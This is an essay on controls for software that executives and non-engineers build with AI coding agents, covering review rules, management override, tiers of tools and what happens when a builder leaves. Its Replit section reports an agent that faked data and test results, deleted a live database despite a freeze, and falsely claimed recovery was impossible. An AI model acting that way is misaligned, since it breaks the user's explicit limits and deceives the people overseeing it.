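Authority, permission and skill are separate, though companies tend to treat them as one thing because they often rise together over a career. A company can remove a chief executive's permission to edit the billing database without reducing her authority to set every price. Skill depends on the system, so even an executive who used to program may not have it. When Goldman Sachs restricted coding agents, it made an exception for its strats, whose work includes building software. An exception for senior staff would not have had that basis. Even the disputed sign-off rule at Amazon concerned senior engineers, whose rank at least reflects technical experience.

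### How Jason Lemkin lost and recovered a database

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people starting software companies. Brock's *Jason Lemkin turns blunders into boons* describes how Lemkin built EchoSign, an electronic-signature company, sold it to Adobe in 2011 and became a vice president there. Fortune (2025) calls him a software engineer, but SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer* presents him as building applications without a developer. He apparently did not know how to program, but he knew the software business far better than most non-engineers do.

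In July 2025, he tried Replit, a service whose agent builds applications and puts them online. He had a prototype within hours, according to SaaStr, and then began building a commercial service to match founders with executives. He and SaaStr spent more than 100 hours on it over nine days.

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) follows posts by SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin. On July 17, he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. The next day, he complained that the agent was hiding bugs with invented data and false test reports. He then discovered that it had deleted his database, although he had declared a freeze and told it to change nothing without permission. SaaStr says the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

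Lemkin said he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr connects those warnings to the freeze, while The Register quotes them after describing a different fault, the agent's invention of 4,000 people. Either way, the warnings were only text for the AI model to read. Replit had no setting that enforced a freeze, and on July 20 the agent broke another freeze within seconds of Lemkin posting about the problem.

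The agent said it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. Like the PocketOS agent's confession, this is weak evidence about why it acted. The accounts agree that the deletion was possible because the agent could change live data while building the application. SaaStr admits it never imagined that the preview and live versions would share a single database.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback couldn't restore the data. He believed this at first, but by July 19 he had found that the rollback worked. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already said that a rollback reverses database changes. The guide described this as a feature of the development environment, so the shared database that exposed the live records to the agent probably also let Lemkin recover them. SaaStr calls the recovery successful but doesn't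 say how many records it restored. SaaStr's later guide describes thousands of entries as "gone" and doesn't mention the recovery, which could mislead anyone who reads only that guide.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on July 20 that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable". NDTV reports that he offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. He also announced several safeguards:

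- Separate databases for development and production, with the agent limited to the development one by default.
- A planning mode in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any.
- Restoration of a whole project with one click, a feature that he said already existed and that Replit then extended.

Replit also gave the agent access to the company's documentation to make it less likely to invent limits on recovery. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that a planning mode doesn't enforce a freeze, since the agent can make changes again as soon as the user leaves that mode.

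Separating the databases is the most important of these safeguards. Replit now says its agent can't modify the production database. But when the user publishes a new version, Replit updates the production database with any changes the agent made to the structure of the development database, including deleted columns and tables. Someone who publishes without checking these changes could therefore still lose live data. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described an earlier version in which developers had to move such changes into production themselves. Replit's *Data recovery* describes a way to restore lost data, but on the Core plan it covers only seven days.

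This was one founder's project in its second week, and Lemkin later wrote that the application would have been unsuitable for production even if it had worked. The project had no reviewer for him to overrule. He could order a freeze and had full access to the application, but the only technical advice he sought about recovery came from the agent that had deleted the data.

### Executives who built prototypes and products

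Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the chief executive of the payments company Klarna, has never been a programmer either. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Klarna and Google CEOs are vibe coding* that he uses Cursor to build a prototype in about 20 minutes, then shows it to his engineers and asks whether the company could do it that way. He says this spares them from trying out ideas, half of which are bad. None of his code is reported to have gone live, so the arrangement resembles the prototype-only rule.

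Gizmodo mocked the executive for making professional engineers review his hobby coding. He may well bring them fewer bad ideas than before, but each one now arrives as a working demonstration from the boss, which is harder to turn down than a suggestion. A working prototype can also lead to unrealistic deadlines. Goedecke argues in *Vibe coding and the silent AI war inside tech companies* that leaders try agents on new projects, where agents work best, and then expect engineers to work ten times faster on everything. He puts his own gain at about 50%. An executive who hands over a prototype should therefore let the engineers estimate how long the real version will take.

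Dan Shipper, who runs Every, a media and software company with about two dozen employees, used Codex to build a document editor called Proof. Every's *When Your Vibe Coded App Goes Viral—And Then Goes Down* (2026) is his account of its public launch. Proof was already a critical tool inside the company when he opened it to the public in March 2026. People created more than 4,000 documents, but the server kept crashing and locked users out of their work. At four in the morning, he was watching an agent search for bugs in code he "didn't understand".

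Proof was more or less stable within a week. Shipper mentions AI review of the code but no review by an engineer before the launch. He thinks an experienced engineer would have guessed the causes of the faults sooner and tried fewer fixes, which is probably right. But many of the faults appeared only under heavy use, so an engineer reading the code beforehand might have missed some of them too.

The project also shows how much code one executive can produce. Proof's repository collected more than 600 pull requests between early January and March 20, or about eight a day, and Shipper made the vast majority of the code changes. At 20 minutes each, an engineer would have needed more than two and a half hours every day to review them:

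8 × 20 minutes = 160 minutes

A company of two dozen people may not have that time to spare, and it is hard for an engineer to tell the chief executive to slow down.

The clearest case of an executive's code going through normal review comes from Meta. DigitalToday reports that Mark Zuckerberg used an AI coding tool to submit three changes to Facebook's code in March 2026. They went through the same review as other engineers' changes before merging. But Zuckerberg wrote Facebook's early code, so we can learn little from this case about executives who can't program. Quiroz-Gutierrez's other example is Google's Sundar Pichai, who also has an engineering background and only made a web page.

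Lemkin's later projects went better. SaaStr says he has released more than ten applications since the summer of 2025 and that people have used them nearly a million times. Its figures are hard to reconcile, since it reports 15,000 to 20,000 monthly users for its main site in one post and 500,000 users in the site's first 45 days in another. Even the lower figure means he built something people use. He now chooses simpler projects, spends about 60% of his time on testing, and advises anyone with a live application to have a developer with security experience review everything.

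These cases can't show how often executives' projects fail, because most became public through the executives' own accounts, and other executives may have kept their failures quiet. They do suggest that an executive who can't program can get useful results from an agent, and the serious trouble starts when the result goes live without an engineer involved.

### Management override

In 2010, Zuckerberg submitted a change that made profile photos clickable. An engineer named Michael Novati blocked it because the formatting was poor, but Zuckerberg merged it anyway. *Zuckerberg Is Writing Code Again. With Claude Code* (2026), a post on the personal blog monkfrom.earth, retells the story from the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*. The fault was minor and no agent was involved, but review of an agent's code could fail in the same way if a chief executive can merge changes that a reviewer has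 rejected.

Auditors use the term "management override" for senior people setting aside controls that everyone else must follow. The idea comes from financial reporting, where a finance chief might tell staff to enter a false figure in the accounts. International auditing standards treat the risk as present in every company, however honest its managers seem. Auditors therefore have to examine accounting entries and look for bias in managers' estimates, even when the company's ordinary controls appear to work.

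For example, accounting staff at WorldCom, the US telephone company that collapsed in 2002, made false entries worth billions of dollars on instructions from above, although some had objected. The company's internal auditors uncovered the entries and took them to the board's audit committee instead of leaving the matter with the finance chief.

This applies to software only by analogy, and an executive who skips code review is more likely to be impatient than dishonest. But the weakness is similar. If the chief executive's account can suspend branch protection, she can bypass the review rule whenever she disagrees with it. The company should remove that power from her account. She would keep her authority and could still order an administrator to suspend the rule, so the system should also notify someone she can't dismiss, such as the head of the audit committee.

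### Whether reviewers object

If reviewers keep quiet about problems in an executive's code, it can be merged without the executive overriding anyone. More than 200 people approved one of Zuckerberg's changes in 2026, and monkfrom.earth suggests that most probably wanted to say they had reviewed the chief executive's code and weren't checking whether it was correct. DigitalToday quotes the head of another AI company asking whether anyone could tell Zuckerberg that his code needed fixing. Both comments are opinions, and there is little direct evidence on how engineers treat an executive's pull request.

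Hospitals provide an analogy with better evidence. In a 1966 experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, an unfamiliar doctor telephoned nurses and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. Of 22 nurses, 21 were about to do it when an observer stopped them. In 1977, Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment with a drug that nurses knew well and allowed them to consult colleagues. Only two of 18 were prepared to give the overdose.

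The samples were small, and a doctor who telephones a nurse doesn't set the nurse's pay, as an executive may set an engineer's. But the difference between the results suggests that people are more willing to refuse a superior when they know the subject and can ask someone else. A billing engineer who reviews a change to billing code and can consult a teammate is in a better position to refuse it than a junior engineer who receives the chief executive's pull request alone.

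A company can check whether its reviewers go easier on executives. If they ask for corrections on 12 of 30 ordinary pull requests but on only one of 30 similar ones from executives, they probably do. With an executive's agreement, the company could also put a known fault into a change under her name and see whether anyone reports it. The test would work best if she then thanked whoever reported the fault.

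### Procedures for exceptions

Executives will sometimes have a good reason to skip the usual process. The table compares four ways to allow this, using the 20% discount.

| Procedure | How it works | What it helps with | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer outside the executive's reporting line | Someone she can't dismiss checks the change before it takes effect | The reviewer can refuse without risking their job | An outsider may not know that customers share a price plan |
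| Access that expires | An administrator lets her change prices for one hour | Old permissions don't pile up | The agent can change the shared plan in seconds |
| Logged reason | She records why she skipped review, and the board sees the list | Frequent exceptions become visible | It doesn't prevent the first mistake |
| Engineer operates the agent | She states the discount, and a billing engineer directs the agent | Someone with the skill makes the technical decisions | The engineer may defer to her, and another engineer still has to review the work |

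For the discount, having an engineer operate the agent helps most, because the executive's decision was sound and the agent made the mistake in carrying it out. She gives up very little, since she still chooses the customer and the price. The journalist Lauren Goode, an English major, worked in a similar way during her time at Notion, a maker of note and document software, where she changed code alongside experienced engineers. But she had no power over them, so her experience doesn't show whether an engineer working beside a chief executive would speak up.

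A reviewer outside the reporting line matters more when the executive stands to gain from the change. If a head of sales wants to change the report that determines his bonus, someone from finance should approve it. This is easy to arrange for most executives but not for the chief executive, because everyone ultimately works for her. The board could appoint an outside engineer to review her changes, or decide in advance that she can't overrule a code owner on billing or security. A company as small as SaaStr, which described itself as 3.5 people and 12 AI agents, would have to pay an outside developer for a few hours of review.

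Expiring access and a logged reason are easy to add and work best alongside one of the other two. SaaStr reached a similar view after losing its database, and now says an agent should access production only with explicit, temporary authorization and a full record. Someone other than the executive has to grant that authorization, because a time limit doesn't restrict her if she can renew her own access every hour.

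### When the decision is urgent

Executives may object that all this is too slow. A chief executive might have ten minutes to keep a customer, and she is accountable for the loss if the customer leaves. This is a fair objection to any procedure that needs a committee or a 20-question form.

The urgent part of an executive's decision often doesn't involve the software. She has the authority to promise a customer a discount on a nine o'clock call, and the billing team can enter it that afternoon, before the next invoice goes out.

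Some changes really can't wait. If the company is charging customers twice, every minute adds to the damage. The chief executive could then call the engineer on duty, who might handle it like this:

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 8:10 | She calls, and the engineer writes down her reason in one sentence |
| 8:12 | The engineer gets access to the billing system for one hour |
| 8:15 | The agent lists the accounts its proposed correction would change |
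| 8:19 | The engineer removes accounts that don't belong on the list and runs the correction |
| 9:12 | The access expires |
| Next day | A second engineer examines the change |

The correction takes nine minutes, including perhaps one for the record. The only real delay is the four minutes the engineer spends on the list, which are also the company's best chance of catching a mistake like the shared price plan. As with other emergency changes, the record has to show that the second review came after the change.

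This requires an engineer on duty, which small companies often can't afford at night. They could set up a switch in advance, like the one for the invoice export, that lets an executive pause all charges and leave the correction to an engineer.

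## Tools that employees build for their own teams

A review rule covers only code that someone submits to the company's repository, even if the chief executive can't override the rule. Much of what non-engineers build with agents is never submitted. It runs on the builder's laptop, inside a spreadsheet, or on an outside hosting service that puts applications online with one click. None of these places has a code owner or branch protection, so no step requires review, and the builder isn't deliberately avoiding it.

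Security software often misses these tools too. Red Access, which sells a product for monitoring them, explains why in an article for The Hacker News (2026). Software that protects a laptop can't distinguish someone building an application in a browser from someone reading the news. Software that stops staff from pasting confidential data into chatbots can't detect an outside application fetching the same data directly from the company's reporting system. Software that lists the outside services staff use may record a hosting platform as one approved supplier, even if staff have put many applications on it.

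### How a sales report becomes a company system

Suppose a sales coordinator at the invoicing company spends every Monday morning adding up orders by region. She has a coding agent write a script that reads a file she downloads from the sales system and produces a table. Only she uses the script, and she knows roughly what the totals should be. At this stage, the company only needs to approve the agent.

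An employee builds a script that produces a report, and two months later nine colleagues receive its table by email, except when she is ill. The report now needs her as its owner and a deputy who can run it. The script also needs a backup, since the only copy is on her laptop. Saving it in the company's repository would be enough.

In the fourth month, her colleagues want the figures on their phones. The agent connects the report to the sales database through her account and publishes it on a hosting service. This takes ten minutes and is the riskiest step so far, so someone should do a security check before the page goes live. The checker would put the page behind the company's login, give the report its own read-only account, and remove the customer names and discounts that the agent included because they were in the same table as the figures.

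Suppose an employee builds a script that totals orders for a Monday overview, and in the seventh month finance starts using the totals to calculate commission. The script never subtracts cancellations, which hardly mattered in the overview, but a salesperson with $30,000 of canceled orders and a 5% commission is now overpaid by $1,500. An engineer should review the code, and someone in finance should confirm what counts as a sale, before anyone's pay depends on the report.

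Nobody at the company decided to build a commission system. Finance may not have told the coordinator about the new use, and the page looked the same before and after. Checking a tool only when it is new will therefore miss most of the risk, so the company has to check again when the tool's users, data or purpose change. Goldman's traders seem to have ended up in a similar situation with prototypes that no engineer had taken over.

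### Spreadsheets and low-code software

A home-made spreadsheet can contribute to a much larger loss than an overpaid commission. In 2012, the chief investment office of the US bank JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, which work much like insurance against borrowers failing to pay. The bank tracked the risk using value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose in a day, and in January 2012 the office switched to a new model for calculating it.

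The U.S. Senate investigation (2013) describes how this happened. An analyst who worked with the traders designed the model, although he had never designed one of this kind and felt rushed. The bank was over its risk limit at the time, and it raised the limit until the new model was ready. The bank's reviewers found operational and mathematical problems and asked for a plan and a completion date for each fix. Nobody set the dates or finished the fixes, but the bank approved the model. The office's reported risk immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million.

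The bank's model in the London Whale case ran on spreadsheets that someone had to fill in by copying and pasting from one to another, according to the bank's own report, quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. Treasury & Risk (2013) reports that an error in one formula lowered the result. Internal reviewers had called the calculation "error prone", but the bank never upgraded its systems to automate it, CFO reports.

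JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told Congress that the new model let the office take more risk and contributed to what happened. The spreadsheets didn't place the trades, though, and the traders had wanted a lower risk figure before anyone made the error.

The analyst was a specialist, so applying this case to a sales coordinator is an inference. But the controls that failed don't depend on who wrote the software. Someone independent should check an important calculation, and the builder should fix serious problems before anyone relies on it. The bank normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months, but it did little testing this time. The coordinator can make a similar comparison on a small scale by adding up the orders by hand for four more Mondays and checking the totals against the tool's, which requires no programming.

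Other spreadsheet safeguards work less well for tools built with agents. A colleague can click on a spreadsheet cell and read the formula, but most of the sales team couldn't read a script and notice that it leaves out cancellations. An agent can also put a tool on the internet, where a mistake can expose data to everyone.

Low-code services, which let staff assemble applications from ready-made parts, had that problem earlier. In 2021, the security company UpGuard found that applications made with Microsoft's Power Apps had exposed 38 million records because a setting that restricted access was off by default. Microsoft then changed the default, which probably prevented more exposures than training would have.

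### Banking rules on software built by users

The European Union's technology rules for financial firms also cover tools that employees build themselves. Firms must review and test the code, and internet-facing systems need security testing. Test environments may hold only anonymized, pseudonymized or randomized data, apart from short, approved exceptions. Because firms apply these duties according to risk, a firm could apply very light checks to the coordinator's Monday table, but it couldn't exempt the commission calculation just because she built it.

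US regulators take a lighter approach. Their April 2026 guidance on banks' models excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rule-based processes, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, although the regulators said banks' existing governance practices should inform their controls on those tools. The OCC, which supervises national banks, says it won't criticize a bank for not following the guidance. JPMorgan's spreadsheets would presumably still count as a model because they made statistical estimates. A report that only adds up orders wouldn't count, even if it determined people's pay, so a US bank would need its own rule to cover it.

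### Flaws and exposed data in AI-built applications

The best measurement of security flaws comes from Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They searched GitHub for traces left by Claude Code and by Lovable, a service that builds and hosts applications, and kept 9,041 applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. Of these, 984 were web applications running online. They drew 200 of the 984 at random, had AI systems audit the code, and had two people check each suspected flaw. They confirmed at least one exploitable flaw in 182 of the 200 applications, or 91%. About two-thirds of the 1,186 flaws were high or critical in severity.

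The most common problem, in 64% of the applications, was access control that let people see or change things they shouldn't. In one application, the agent left a note to add the password check later but never added it, so anyone who knew a user's email address could log in. The coordinator could easily miss a fault like this on her own page, because she would type her real password and get in.

The 15 smallest applications averaged only about two flaws each, but they had the most flaws relative to their length. However, the sample is public code on GitHub, and nobody knows how many of the builders were non-engineers. An internal tool behind a company login also has far fewer potential attackers. The 91% figure is therefore a reason not to put unreviewed applications online, but it doesn't measure the rate for tools inside companies.

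To measure exposed data, Red Access researchers searched Google and Bing for pages on the domains of four hosting platforms, as PPC Land describes. They found 380,000 publicly accessible items. About 5,000 looked corporate, and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that all 5,000 did, but Red Access's own article gives the lower number, and TechTarget also puts the share at 40%.

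A search engine finds only public pages, so the count mostly missed applications that require a login. The 2,000 were also only about 0.5% of everything the search found. The 40% is therefore not the share of all company-built applications that leak data.

The hosting companies disputed the findings. Replit's chief executive said that public applications are supposed to be accessible, and Base44 said the owners of two applications had made them public on purpose. Lovable and Base44 complained that Red Access hadn't given them the addresses to check. These are reasonable objections to the total, but Axios opened several applications and found a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and a cabinet supplier's unredacted conversations with customers. On some platforms, an application was public unless its builder changed the setting, much as with Power Apps five years earlier.

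In 2025, the security company Escape examined 5,600 AI-built applications and reported more than 2,000 serious flaws, 400 exposed secrets and 175 cases of exposed personal data, according to Shadow AI Watch. One application can have many flaws, so these counts don't show how many applications were affected.

Deng and colleagues also tested ways to reduce flaws. For 70 of the flaws, they recreated the situation in which the flaw had arisen and had an agent redo the task three times under each of eight conditions. The table shows six of these conditions.

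| Condition | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Short request in ordinary language | 25.7% |
| Same request, plus "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Same request, with security instructions installed in the agent | 11.9% |
| Same request, plus "review your changes" | 23.8% |
| Same request, with a stronger model | 26.2% |
| Detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

The researchers think the surprising result in the last row occurred because the agent followed the detailed instructions so literally that it used less of its own judgment about security. A non-engineer should therefore describe the result she wants and avoid copying technical instructions she doesn't understand. Adding "ready for production" is easy, but the flaw still came back in about one run in nine.

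Across all eight conditions, a flaw returned in 434 runs. In 90 of those runs, the agent recognized the risk and wrote the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment. A company could require builders to send any such warning to an engineer before they publish the tool.

### ABC Legal moves its agents off desktops

ABC Legal, a US company that delivers legal documents, gave its 1,100 employees access to Claude in 2026, and many of them began automating their own work. The automations ran as scheduled tasks on individual desktops, so nobody could see which ones existed, what they cost or whether they had run the night before. Anthropic's *How ABC Legal turned every employee into a builder* (2026) describes how the chief technology officer, Brandon Fuller, moved the automations to Anthropic's central hosting service. This account is a customer story published by Anthropic, which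 sells both products.

Fuller spent a week preparing two templates, one for agents that run on a schedule and one for agents that start when something happens, such as a court returning a document. He then had a 15-person committee from finance, marketing, operations and development build agents with Claude Code. None of them was a software developer. Each member copied a template and described the job, and Claude Code wrote the instructions and settings. All 15 had working agents within a week. They trained their colleagues, and within a month more than 50 agents were running, each with a name, an owner and a single job.

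Anthropic lists seven lessons from the project. Vonk (2026), in *The hurdle was git, not the AI*, reduces the governance to four rules:

- Each agent's instructions and settings are text in a shared repository, and nobody changes them except through a pull request.
- A new agent only recommends. It may act alone once its recommendations have matched people's decisions often enough.
- When an agent takes part in a decision, staff put the decision in the form of a pull request, so that it comes with comments, an approval and a history.
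- Feedback from staff becomes a proposed change to the agent's instructions, which a person must approve.

Vonk also notes the rules' drawbacks. Everyone has to learn git, the software that tracks changes in a repository, which Fuller found harder to teach than the AI. Someone has to read the recommendations. A decision reached by talking around a table may not fit in a pull request. The feedback rule also needs two extra agents for each agent it covers.

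The first rule solves the problem that ABC Legal started with, because the repository is also a list of what staff have built. It is less clear how much protection the pull requests give. Fuller says the non-developers now send them "to each other", and merging one automatically deploys the agent. If one account manager approves another's agent, perhaps neither can judge what it might do to a database. Anthropic writes that agents' credentials go into the repository's files, but elsewhere mentions a separate credential vault. If the files hold the passwords themselves, ABC Legal has the same problem as users whose saved approvals contain passwords.

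The rule about earning trust depends on how the company measures agreement. One ABC Legal agent checks completed jobs and agrees with the compliance team about 98% of the time. If the team rejects only 2% of jobs, an agent that approved everything would agree just as often, so the company should also count how many of the bad jobs the agent catches.

About 310 employees, or 28%, use Claude in their daily work. As Vonk points out, the story includes no mention of mistakes, rollbacks or rejected pull requests. It is good evidence that non-engineers can learn to work through a repository in a few weeks, but it provides little information about how well their agents perform.

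### Three tiers of tools

Engineers can't review fifty agents equally closely, and most don't need close review. A company can sort tools by how sensitive their data is, how many people use them, whether they can change other systems, and how much harm a failure would cause.

| | Personal | Team | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Public or ordinary internal data | Data meant only for the team | Personal or confidential data |
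| Users | The builder | One team | Several teams, or anyone outside the company |
| Changes to other systems | None | Drafts that a person checks and sends | Changes made or data sent automatically |
| Cost of failure | An hour of rework | A day of rework | Lost money, harm to customers or a legal breach |
| Requirements | An approved agent and no web address | An owner, a deputy, a copy in the repository, an expiry date and a security check before it goes online | All of these, plus an engineer's review, its own narrow account and a tested way to recover |

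A tool's overall tier should be the highest tier it receives in any of the first four rows. Averaging the rows would assign a middle tier to a tool that has only one user but can delete the customer database.

Three examples show how the policy would apply. The first is a script that turns a manager's meeting notes into a to-do list, and the second is the sales report after finance starts using it. The third is a real agent at ABC Legal. Every day, it collects records of delivered legal documents from a database and sends them to a customer's server. An account manager who had never automated anything built it in about an hour.

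| | To-do list | Sales report | ABC Legal's delivery agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Personal | Team | Critical |
| Users | Personal | Critical | Critical |
| Changes to other systems | Personal | Personal | Critical |
| Cost of failure | Personal | Critical | Critical |
| Result | Personal | Critical | Critical |

The sales report can't change any other system, so it belonged in the team tier until finance adopted it. The delivery agent has been critical from its first day, although it took only an hour to build, because one wrong filter could send a customer someone else's legal records.

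### Inventories, owners and expiry dates

A company can't assign a tier to a tool it doesn't know about, so it needs an inventory. Red Access suggests asking staff what they have built and telling them it is a count, not an investigation. The company should record which systems each tool connects to, how it connects, and whether outsiders can open it. It can also repeat Red Access's search with its own name added, as Shadow AI Watch recommends. The search takes an afternoon and finds the most urgent cases, but it misses everything on laptops.

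People are more likely to report a tool if they get something in return. Offering free hosting and help with repairs would probably lead employees to report more tools than threatening them would. Cox, another customer interviewed by Anthropic, found that many employees were already building agents on other platforms. When the company told them that Claude Code was available, they rebuilt those agents in it. Vonk suggests letting people build freely as long as everything ends up in a shared repository.

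One person, rather than a whole department, should own each team tool and each critical tool, so that people know whom to contact about a wrong figure. The owner needs to know what the tool is for, who depends on it and when its rules change, but doesn't need to read code. For critical tools, an engineering team should also agree to maintain the code.

An expiry date catches tools that people have stopped using or thinking about. The owner of a team tool could get a message every six months asking whether anyone still uses it and whether its users, data or purpose have changed. If the owner doesn't answer, the company switches the tool off and keeps a copy. With 200 tools and five minutes for each renewal, this would take about 33 hours a year across the whole company:

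200 × 2 × 5 minutes = 2,000 minutes

A critical tool shouldn't switch off automatically when its owner misses an email, because that could stop people's pay. The reminder should go to the owner's manager instead. Expiry works only if the company controls the tool's hosting or its credential, which is another reason to move tools off desktops.

### When the builder leaves

Suppose the sales coordinator resigns in the tenth month, and the company never did the security check. The IT department closes her account on her last day, as it should. European Union rules require financial firms to withdraw access without undue delay when someone leaves. But the report page reads the database through her account, so it stops updating, and finance pays the next commission based on old figures. She had also registered with the hosting service under her personal email address, so the company can't take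 the page down, and she can still open it.

If an employee leaves and her account stays open, the report she built will keep running, but she will still have a way into the database. The company can avoid this trade-off by giving the report its own account before she leaves. When she gives notice, her manager should get a list of her tools from the inventory and find a new owner for each one. The company should then move the hosting to an account it controls, replace any keys she could have copied, and disconnect each tool from her account a week before she leaves, so that she can help if something breaks.

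The coordinator's successor can have an agent explain what the script does, but not why the team leaves one large customer out of the regional totals. The coordinator should spend her last afternoon writing down such reasons.
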